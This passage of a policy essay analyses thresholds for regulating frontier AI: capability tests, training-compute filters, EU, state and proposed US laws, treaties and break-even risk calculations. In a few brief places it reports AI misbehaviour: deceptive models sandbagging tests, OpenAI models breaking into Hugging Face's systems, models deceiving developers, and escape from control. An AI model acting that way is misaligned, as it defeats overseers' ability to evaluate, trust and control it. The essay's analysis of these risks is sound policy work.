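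Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Small changes in a question's wording can change the score greatly, so a low score may only mean that the question was badly worded. Developers can choose tests that suit them or train a model to do poorly on a particular test while keeping the underlying ability. Heim and Koessler add that a deceptive model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

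Capability tests also come late. A developer has to decide how well to protect a model's weights before training begins, when there is no model to test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out a further problem. If a law applies only to developers whose models have shown a dangerous ability, developers have a reason not to look for one. This is a serious objection to using capabilities to decide who must follow the law. It matters much less if the law already requires developers to test for dangerous abilities based on something else, such as training compute.

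### From a threat scenario to a capability threshold

Somebody also has to decide which capability to measure and how much of it is too much. Koessler and colleagues recommend three steps. The company or regulator first sets a limit on risk, then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold.

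OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks can serve as an example. The following scenario is a reconstruction of how someone could arrive at the first part of its definition, which concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws:

1. The actor is a small group that wants to cause mass harm but has no expert hackers. A government with a large hacking force matters less here, because the model adds less to what it can already do.
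2. The bottleneck is expertise. Owners of well-defended systems repair the flaws they know about, so an attacker has to discover new ones and turn them into working attacks. Few people can do this.
3. The model would help by doing that work itself. This explains why the definition specifies unknown flaws, well-defended systems and no human help. A model that only makes expert hackers faster would not meet it.
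4. The harm would be an attack on something like a power grid or a hospital network, on a scale that OpenAI counts as severe.
5. The test replaces the power grid with a safer target. OpenAI had Astra attack a hardened web browser, which is a good test of whether the model can find and exploit unknown flaws. But a browser has no staff who might notice an intrusion and shut the system down, so success in the test does not show that the whole attack would succeed.

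Meta's February 2025 policy starts with the harm instead. As the Frontier Model Forum describes this approach, the developer lists outcomes it considers intolerable and the scenarios that could lead to them, then tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. A model that gives no more help than existing tools would not uniquely enable a scenario.

Neither approach establishes how likely the harm is. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to the probability. A calculation with invented numbers shows why the probability matters. Suppose that:

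- a government will accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that a model leads to a catastrophic cyberattack;
- 20 groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack;
- one successful break-in out of 50 would cause severe harm.

If each group has a chance *p* of breaking in, the yearly chance of catastrophe is about 20 × *p* × 1/50, or 0.4*p*. This reaches 1 in 1,000 when *p* is 1 in 400, so the capability threshold should be the point at which the model gives such a group that chance of breaking in. If only two groups a year would try, the threshold rises to 1 in 40.

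The number of groups changes the threshold tenfold, and intelligence agencies are more likely to know that number than an AI company is. A test on a web browser also probably could not distinguish a model that gives attackers a 1-in-400 chance from one that gives them a 1-in-40 chance.

Koessler and colleagues warn that ignoring probability can make thresholds too strict, for example when the people who would misuse a model have no access to it. It can also make them too lax. Karnofsky's example of a threshold for weapons advice was giving a malicious amateur a 10% chance of success. If one such person tried each year, a model slightly below that threshold could still lead to a catastrophe about once a decade. His buffer would reduce this risk, but nobody has calculated by how much.

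### Compute as a first filter

Thorough testing is too expensive to require for every model, so Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute to decide which models need it.

A developer can work out a model's training compute from its number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts, and the amount of training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer can also calculate compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and the speed they actually achieve. The European Commission (2025) includes both approaches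 in its guidelines for AI developers.

A large training run requires so much planning that the developer knows before it starts approximately how much compute it will use. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* uses this to explain why developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU threshold, even if training hasn't finished.

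Companies that rent out chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. This works less well for a developer with its own data centers, since no outside company rents it the chips. Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, is more pessimistic and considers verification one of the structural obstacles to regulating frontier AI development worldwide.

Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to game. A developer can make a model do badly on a test without losing anything of value, but training the model with less compute and the same methods usually makes it worse. Better methods weaken this protection. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites estimates that improved algorithms contribute as much as doubling training compute every nine months would. Heim and Koessler call this progress rather than evasion.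 The distinction matters for deciding whether to punish a developer, but it doesn't change how dangerous a model below the threshold is.

The main weakness of compute as a measure is that it is only indirectly related to harm. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean more risk. Each relationship is imperfect, and the imperfections compound. If the correlation at each step were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, a simple linear model would give an overall correlation of only about 0.5.

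#### What counts as training?

Training compute is easy to calculate once everyone agrees on what to include. Developers first train a model on a huge body of general data (pre-training), then improve it with further training on particular tasks. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the later stages usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of, and that other companies often modify a model many times after its release. The EU also counts the later stages and the compute used to generate artificial training data.

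By 2025 this difference had become more important. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that later training consumed 10% to 20% of total compute, and many observers expected the share to grow. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 20% of its total compute in later stages would use 9 × 10^25 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, in total. It would be below a threshold of 10^26 by Heim and Koessler's method and above it by the EU's.

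Ball and Ramakrishnan also note that when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, it is unclear whether the repeated work counts. If models eventually keep learning while people use them, training might never end. Legislators can answer these questions in law, but they would have to keep doing so as methods change, and states might give different answers.

Some researchers would prefer to measure effective compute, which treats better algorithms as if they were additional compute. If a new method lets a developer match an older model with a quarter of the compute, each operation counts as four. Heim and Koessler think the idea is promising for companies' own use but advise against it in regulation for now. Someone has to choose a test to decide whether two models match, which brings back many of the problems of capability tests.

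#### How the measures work together

Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold to determine which developers must notify the government, test their models and assess the risks. Capability tests, rather than compute, would then mostly determine which safeguards those models need. Koessler and colleagues would also use risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds.

Other regulators use simple measures to select cases for detailed investigation. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before carrying out a full ecological assessment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to society.

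Heim and Koessler allow a few exceptions. A developer might have to protect a large model's weights against theft from the start of training, before anyone can test the model, but it should be able to relax the protection if later tests show that the model is safe enough. The EU similarly lets a developer above its threshold contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

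This scheme is the best use of the available measures because it uses compute only to select models for testing. But the errors at each stage combine. If the compute threshold selects nine out of ten dangerous models and the tests identify eight out of ten of those, the system finds only 72% of dangerous models. The scheme also depends on pre-training remaining important. Caputo (2025) argues that regulators can roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources that go into pre-training, but sees growing evidence that progress through pre-training is coming to an end.

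### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The two best-known compute thresholds came from comparisons with the largest models of the time, not from a measurement of how much compute makes a model dangerous.

The AI Act targets models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is one of them. According to the European Commission, the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that 10^26 FLOP is about five times the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, which puts GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that December, was also above the EU threshold. By July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model whose developer had officially reported crossing it, a few more that had probably done so, and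 perhaps a handful of others.

The American threshold of 10^26 was above every known model when President Biden signed his executive order in October 2023. Some earlier proposals had set the threshold at the level of then-current models, while others had set it higher than anything in use, at 10^26 or 10^27. The EU took the first approach and the United States took the second, which explains most of the tenfold difference between their thresholds.

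ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reports that people who helped write the American rules saw the threshold as an imperfect starting point for separating the best current models from the next generation. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind a 2024 California bill with the same threshold, gave a better argument. He wrote that the threshold excluded many models that "lack the ability to cause critical harm", because people had already tested existing models for highly hazardous capabilities. On this view, 10^26 marked the limit of what people had tested. That is a reason to examine larger models closely, but it doesn't show whether they are dangerous.

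Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research division of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that there was no clear scientific support for using compute thresholds as a measure of risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise found nothing in the research literature to suggest that models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP are particularly likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe.

It would have been hard to find such evidence in advance. Some abilities appear to arrive suddenly as models grow. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, for example, early versions scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, then performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Researchers could locate that jump only by training models on both sides of it. Some researchers think such jumps are partly a product of how the tests are scored, but either way, nobody had a formula for predicting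 the compute at which a model becomes useful for making weapons.

Under the preamble to the AI Act, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. In 2023 the 10^25 threshold identified the most capable models fairly well, but nobody had shown that it predicted risk. The figure was based on the leading models of 2023, so unless somebody updates it, it will stop singling out the leading models as developers train larger ones.

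The case for choosing numbers this way is that people understand the newest models least. Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the current frontier the most important to include, because they may have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. That is a sensible basis for a screening threshold but a weak one for a restricting threshold.

### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by applying the threshold to companies instead of models. Their sample law would regulate a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They give the amount as an example and leave open what the company would then have to do, which could range from publishing information to accepting inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

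Ball and Ramakrishnan first argue that the technology changes quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more computing power on each question, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, though it almost certainly fell below the California bill's threshold. A law that covered OpenAI as a company would have applied to both models without anyone having to calculate their training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of leading companies, which they put at five to ten in the United States, to change much more slowly than the models.

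They also point to dangers that do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a method for training powerful models, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart. One might be good at long tasks but lack secret information about biological weapons, while a weaker one has it. A rule applied only to the stronger model would miss the combined danger.

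Regulating the company avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to say how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies report at regular intervals on any major new abilities they have found, and file an extra report before taking a step likely to make their systems much more capable.

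American law regulates banks as whole companies, because a bank's products change quickly and a management failure can suddenly make a safe product risky. It mainly regulates medicines one by one, because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. AI is more like banking, at least while the developer runs the model on its own servers and can change it from one day to the next.

One objection is that a company could divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators know how to deal with this, for instance by treating businesses under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. This reply is convincing for well-known American companies, but less convincing for foreign developers whose accounts American regulators cannot examine.

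A more serious objection is that small companies may eventually be able to build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They argue that the largest developers would still need special attention, and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. The problem also grows if the dollar threshold stays the same. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every two years. At that rate, a company just under the $1 billion threshold could buy eight times as much compute after six years, and better algorithms would let it do more with each operation.

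A revenue threshold would miss a new company that has billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell. A threshold based on research spending would include it. Revenue does show whether a company can afford to comply, and it gives some idea of how many customers the company has. It might be more useful for deciding which developers can bear a heavy reporting burden than for finding the ones with the most advanced models.

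A regulator cannot use either figure to decide which model to hold back. A company that spends $5 billion a year may have dozens of models, most of them harmless, so a rule that restricts releases would also need capability tests. Spending can therefore replace compute as the first filter in Heim and Koessler's scheme, but regulators would still need the later stages.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a compromise, in which the law would cover everything a developer does once it has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Compute would still be difficult to measure, but the developer's smaller models would no longer be exempt just because each was below the threshold. OpenAI would have had to account for o1-mini if it had trained another model above the threshold.

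## What do existing and proposed laws require above their thresholds?

California, New York and Illinois have adopted thresholds based on both compute and company size, much like the compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan considered. Their laws cover any developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and has no revenue condition. In the US Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would combine a threshold of 10^26 operations with conditions on revenue and spending.

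Above its threshold, a law can require disclosure, an outside audit or particular safeguards, or it can let someone block the model. A safeguard requirement delays a model only if the developer has to wait until the safeguard is ready.

| Law | Disclosure | Outside audit | Required safeguards | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | To the Commission | The Commission may evaluate the model | Risk mitigation and protection against theft | Yes, held by the Commission |
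| California SB 53 | To the public and the state | None | Those in the developer's own policy | None |
| New York RAISE Act | To the public and the state | None | Those in the developer's own policy | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | To the public and the state | Yearly, from 2028 | Those in the developer's own policy | None |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | To the public and the Commerce Department | Yearly, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Those in the developer's own policy, which must meet federal minimum requirements | Yes, held by the Secretary of Commerce |

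The American laws enacted so far are almost entirely screening rules. The EU has the power to restrict models, but crossing 10^25 FLOP does not trigger it by itself.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and served as the template for the other two. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight,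 or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds and safeguards, but the state does not choose either. Developers must also publish a report on each new model, but they may do so on the day they release it, so nobody outside the company is guaranteed time to read the report and object before release. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

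The closest SB 53 comes to a restriction is requiring a large developer to comply with its own framework. If a company promises to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready and then breaks the promise, the attorney general can sue. That turns a voluntary if-then commitment into a legal duty. But the developer writes the commitment and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore appears to let a company loosen its framework, release a model under the looser version, and publish its justification afterwards.

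The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, while a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $104 million by Clark's figures. Smaller developers above the compute threshold also have to publish reports on their models, but the civil penalty applies only to large developers.

Incident reporting has a similar gap. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. But theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. If a model breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, the incident might not count unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

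In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. SB 53 originally required independent audits starting in 2030, but its sponsors dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

New York came closer to enacting a restriction. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to amend it. The amendment, in the New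 York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one built around transparency and reporting. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It remains stricter than California's in some ways. Pozza, Scott and White point out that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will also be able to write and enforce rules under the act.

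Illinois then adopted the kind of audit requirement that California had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later. The law's thresholds closely follow California's and New York's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and its maximum penalties match New York's.

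The auditor checks whether the developer is complying with the law, which includes following its own framework. This is useful against a company that ignores strong promises, but much less useful against one whose promises are weak, because it can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, defends the states' approach by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to keep particular tests and safeguards out of a statute, but a weaker one for leaving the state without any power to stop a model, since a legislature could grant that power without specifying the technology.

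### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" unless the developer successfully contests this. The developer may still release the model but must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The developer must also test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The 10^25 threshold remains in force, though some people think it is already out of date.

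These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. According to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models*, it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, far more than California's $1 million.

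The Commission would normally reach a restriction in stages. It can ask the developer for documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself. It can also begin an evaluation after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to limit the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission therefore uses the compute threshold to identify the models that get the closest attention, then judges their risk before deciding whether any must come off the market. Heim and Koessler recommend this sequence, except that the Act names no test result at which the Commission must act.

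A voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to set their own limit on acceptable systemic risk in advance and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it.

EU legislators have written a firmer if-then rule for a different harm, with no compute threshold. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, explains a new ban on AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers any other system from which people could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The capability triggers the restriction, and the safeguards lift it. Legislators probably found this rule easier to agree on because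 the harm was already widespread, so nobody had to estimate whether it would happen.

### Federal rules in the United States

The federal government's 2023 executive order required only disclosure. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, share their test results, and describe how they protected the model's weights. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. The order did not let officials stop a model because of a bad test result, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

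Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the executive branch has since reversed course and moved toward evaluating models before release. A 2025 bill in Congress, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have the Department of Energy test models above 10^26 operations for dangers such as loss of control and scheming. Some of the tests would be classified. Developers would have to take part in the program before deploying a model, but passing the tests would not itself be a condition of deployment. Evaluation before release can only identify dangerous models unless someone has the authority to act on the results.

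### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would provide this authority. It is not law. The latest action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is the bill's referral to two House committees the same day.

The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers:

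- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit. This tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months.
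- A very large developer must also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The conditions here are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

A developer must meet both conditions to move up a tier, so a startup with $2 billion in spending but no revenue would be exempt from the framework and the audit. The government could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

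The licensed verifiers are the bill's main improvement on Illinois's law. The yearly audit checks whether the developer followed its framework, while a verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The verifier reports at least every six months and has access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. The government must revoke a verifier's license if its methods become obsolete or it approves a model that turns out to be inadequately protected.

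"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Few rules in this field are so explicit about how much risk is acceptable. The standard is hard to apply because a verifier has to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. It may also be more permissive than it sounds. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and the worst plausible disaster would cost $1 trillion. The model would meet the standard even if the chance of disaster were just under 2%, far more than regulators of aircraft or nuclear power would accept.

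A verifier can recommend changes but can't order them. Within 14 days, the developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether this is enough. The department may be able to make some corrections compulsory through regulations, but the bill doesn't require a developer to adopt every recommendation.

The power to block belongs to the Secretary of Commerce. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the case, and the Secretary may also act without a referral. An order could suspend all or part of a model's development, release or internal use. In its simplest form, the process would run as follows:

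1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and reach a decision. The burden of justifying the order is on the Secretary.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary may replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding based on facts.
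4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

An order could hold back a model for up to 135 days without a renewal. OpenAI announced its pause on Astra less than four weeks before releasing the model, so even the provisional stage of an order could last longer than a voluntary delay like this one. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

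This is a restricting threshold with a proper lifting condition. Every order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must withdraw it once those criteria are met or the imminent risk has passed. The trigger is much less exact. The bill uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion but gives no minimum probability. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which is confusing because a *risk* can be present today even if the disaster is a year away. Read literally, the definition could let the Secretary act on many models that nobody expects to cause harm this month, though a court might well read "imminent" more narrowly.

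The bill would also take some powers away. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. States could no longer impose their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the intended targets. None of those three laws lets a state block a model, so the federal power would mean more restriction overall, provided that somebody was willing to use it.

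### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. California uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to describe the risks a developer has to plan for, while Anthropic's draft makes them part of the condition for blocking a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, must involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

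Under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model and prove its case there. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect before court review, and a court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Anthropic's process protects developers better from a mistaken or hostile government, but it probably takes longer to stop a dangerous model, which is a strange choice for a power that applies only in emergencies.

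The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't also require the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it. This is a fair complaint, although the court would already have found an imminent catastrophic risk before weighing these harms. Calvin also thinks the draft would make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is under existing law, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

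Critics were equally unhappy that evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would not let the department respond by setting standards for them. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that do AI research.

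Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. He did not commit the company to licensed evaluators or to an emergency power that works without a court.

### Treaties that would prohibit training

All of these laws and bills let a developer train a model of any size unless somebody intervenes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues instead propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Governments would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. To enforce this, countries would track AI chips and move all but the smallest clusters into facilities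 that inspectors could watch.

Training with 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million at the 2024 prices in Clark's calculation and uses about a twentieth of the compute estimated for GPT-4, so the ban would affect far more than the largest companies. Most models above the threshold would be harmless, but a developer could not get an exemption by proving that its model was harmless. The ban is therefore a form of strong precaution that applies only above a threshold, and it has the high rate of false positives that makes compute a poor basis for restricting individual models.

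Its supporters can answer that they want to stop progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until researchers know how to control it, and that they doubt tests would give enough warning. For that purpose, it matters more that inspectors can check the limit than that it separates dangerous models from safe ones. The limit also has to be well below today's largest models because better algorithms would let developers do more with the compute they were still allowed. The argument is consistent, but it depends on believing both that superintelligence may be close and that it would be unsafe to get any closer before stopping.

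*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which crossing a compute threshold would trigger only an audit of the model and of the developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Developers that passed could continue, which makes the treaty easier to accept for governments that doubt the danger. But those governments would have to let a foreign-led body halt development at their most valuable companies based on an audit, and agree beforehand on which risks are unacceptable.

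## Where should the line go when both kinds of error are costly?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. A similar comparison gives the probability of danger above which restricting a model is worthwhile. Doctors reason the same way when they decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain.

Let C be the cost of restricting a safe model, including what its users lose, and let H be the expected harm from leaving a dangerous model free. Let *p* be the probability that a particular model is dangerous. Restricting it wastes C if it is safe, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)C. Leaving it free costs H if it is dangerous, so the expected loss is *p*H. Restriction is better when *p*H > (1 − *p*)C, which rearranges to:

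*p* > C/(C + H)

Suppose a restriction costs $100 million, and a dangerous model left unrestricted has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $990 billion. The expected loss from leaving a dangerous model unrestricted, H, is then $9.9 billion, or 99 times the cost of the restriction, C. The break-even probability that the model is dangerous is therefore 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

The formula assumes that the restriction prevents all the harm. If safeguards would prevent only half of it, only half of H counts, and the break-even probability rises to about 2%.

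The break-even point also depends on whose losses are counted. The developer bears much of C, while other people would suffer most of H. A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of H would put the break-even point at about 9% and release models that everyone else would want it to hold back. This supports the view of Koessler and colleagues that regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

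### What an imperfect test can do

Suppose 2 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test correctly classifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. On average, it flags 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, or 11.6 in all. About 84.5% of the flagged models are therefore safe, and any developer whose model was flagged could truthfully say that the test was probably wrong about it.

Restricting the flagged models is still right. Each has a 15.5% chance of being dangerous, far above the break-even point of 1%, while a model that the test clears has only a 0.2% chance. A threshold isn't necessarily too strict just because most of the models it flags are safe.

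Before the test, every model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. That is also above 1%, so without the test, a regulator who followed the formula would restrict all 100 models. In this example, the test is useful mainly because it lets the regulator leave 88 safe models unrestricted.

### A cheap filter before an expensive test

The table compares testing every model with testing only those selected by an easy-to-apply filter, such as training compute. The narrow filter selects 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. The wide filter selects 99% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones. H is still 99 times C.

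| Policy | Models tested | Safe models restricted | Dangerous models left free | Loss, before the cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict nothing | 0 | 0 | 2 | 198C |
| Restrict everything | 0 | 98 | 0 | 98C |
| Test everything | 100 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 29.6C |
| Narrow filter, then test | 31 | 2.9 | 0.38 | 40.6C |
| Wide filter, then test | 51 | 4.9 | 0.22 | 26.5C |

The narrow filter avoids 69 tests but misses more dangerous models. It is worth using only if a test costs more than about 16% of C. The wide filter is better than testing everything even if tests are free, because the test can't wrongly flag a safe model that the filter has already excluded.

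Regulators should therefore set the first threshold low and accept many false positives there, since each leads only to a test. The calculation assumes that the test works equally well on whatever the filter selects. It also assumes that the filter catches nearly all the dangerous models, which is doubtful if some of them are small.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for companies. It recommends a basic level of audit for frontier AI in general and a deeper level for the most advanced developers. In the deeper audit, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements.

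### When nobody knows the numbers

Nobody can measure the harm, H, but a regulator may not need to know it precisely. In the example where every model is tested, the best policy is to restrict flagged models and leave the rest unrestricted whenever H is between about 5 and 441 times C. Two people whose estimates of H differ by a factor of 40 could therefore still favor the same policy, as long as both estimates fall within that range.

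Disagreement about how many models are dangerous is harder to accommodate. If H is 99 times C, acting on the test result is right as long as between 0.11% and 8.3% of models are dangerous. Someone who thinks the share is lower would release even flagged models, and someone who thinks it is higher would restrict even models that pass. Karnofsky hoped that optimists and pessimists could agree to the same if-then commitment, but only people whose estimates fall within this range have reason to act on the result.

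The formula also gives no useful guidance to someone who treats H as infinite, for instance because the harm is human extinction. The break-even probability then falls to zero, so any model with the slightest chance of being dangerous has to be restricted, as under strong precaution.

C should be easier to estimate than H because developers pay much of it, but they publish few figures. A regulator would probably learn more about where to put the threshold by asking for those figures than by reading another argument about the size of H.

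### Tests that understate what a model can do

The 90% accuracy in the example may be too high. Testers have to get the model to show its full ability (elicitation), and a poor attempt can make a dangerous model look safe.

One simple technique is to run the model several times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one success 89% of the time. A tester who tries only once will therefore usually record a failure, even though an attacker who can recognize a working answer could succeed by trying repeatedly.

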